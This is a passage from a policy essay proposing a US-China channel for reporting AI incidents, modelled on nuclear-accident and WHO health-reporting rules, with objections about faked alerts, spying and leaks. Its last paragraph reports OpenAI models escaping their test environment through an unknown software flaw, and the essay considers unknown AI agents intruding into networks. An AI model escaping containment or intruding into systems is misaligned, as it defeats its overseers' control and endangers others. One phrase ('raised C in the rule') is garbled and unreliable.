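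The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. Both duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government decided for itself whether it could.

Washington is not known to have told Moscow about the false alarm of November 1979 before the press reported it. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's false alarm of 1983 secret until the 1990s. Either government could have argued that no risk of war had arisen. Moscow did better in October 1986, when it told Washington within about a day that an explosion had crippled one of its nuclear-armed submarines near Bermuda, although American forces would probably have found the burning submarine anyway.

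The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 led to a wider agreement. Moscow admitted the accident two days after the explosion, only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted a convention on early notification, which the United States and China both joined. It requires a country to report a nuclear accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. The country must first give the time, exact place and nature of the accident, then facts that help others protect themselves. An AI alert could follow the same order.

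Compliance has been mixed. Japan informed the International Atomic Energy Agency on the day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

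The International Health Regulations, whose 2005 revision took effect in 2007, have the most practical threshold for reporting. Officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two, they must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Duty officers could answer similar questions about an AI incident more quickly than they could agree on the meaning of "serious".

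A clear threshold did not guarantee quick reporting of Covid-19. The WHO's office in China found a public notice about the outbreak on a Wuhan website on 31 December 2019. The organisation asked Beijing for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Honest reporting can also harm the country that does it. South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant in November 2021, and within days the United States and many other countries barred travellers from southern Africa. These bans raised C in the rule for the next government with bad news to report.

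Governments reported most readily when others were likely to find out anyway. Sweden's radiation detectors and the WHO's searches of public websites made concealment harder, and a hacked organisation's logs could do the same for AI incidents. The two countries should therefore agree on a procedure for queries as well as alerts. Beijing could write that it had found an unknown AI agent in a network and ask whether it was American, and Washington would have 24 hours to give a first answer, even if only "we are still checking".

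### Objections to sharing incidents

A government that had ordered a ramming could send the same message about a stray boat. The message should therefore never require the receiving side to lower its guard, and the Chinese captain should steer away whether he believes it or not. If the president had approved the wording in advance, Washington could also make its message harder to fake by promising in the second message not to treat disabling the boat as an attack. An attacker would be more reluctant than an honest sender to make that promise, because it would invite China to destroy a weapon rather than a boat that the sender could not control.

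False reports would also make later true ones less believable. That would matter to a government that expects to need the channel again, but not to one that needs to lie only once, at the start of a war.

Intelligence officers may object that the channel would help the other side spy. Bessent defended the American proposal as a move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*), but reporting a failure also reveals what a country can do. If China reported an intrusion ten minutes after it began, American hackers would learn how quickly that network's defenders react. Either side could also invent an incident to see how the other responds.

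Limiting the channel to technical facts, as Karson and Koh propose, answers part of this objection. A fixed form also helps because it leaves neither side room to ask extra questions. Senders could also round the times, so that an alert about an intrusion gives the hour but not the minute. Rounding wouldn't work for the drone boat, where minutes matter, but an exact time would reveal little there because the Chinese crew can already see the boat.

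Leaks are a more serious problem for AI agents than for boats. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. If Washington had described that flaw to Beijing before engineers fixed it, Chinese hackers could have used it. The first alert should therefore identify the affected system and include instructions for recognising and blocking the intruder, but leave out how the model got in if other systems still have the flaw. The victim may need that detail to keep the intruder out, so the sender should also give a deadline for supplying it.
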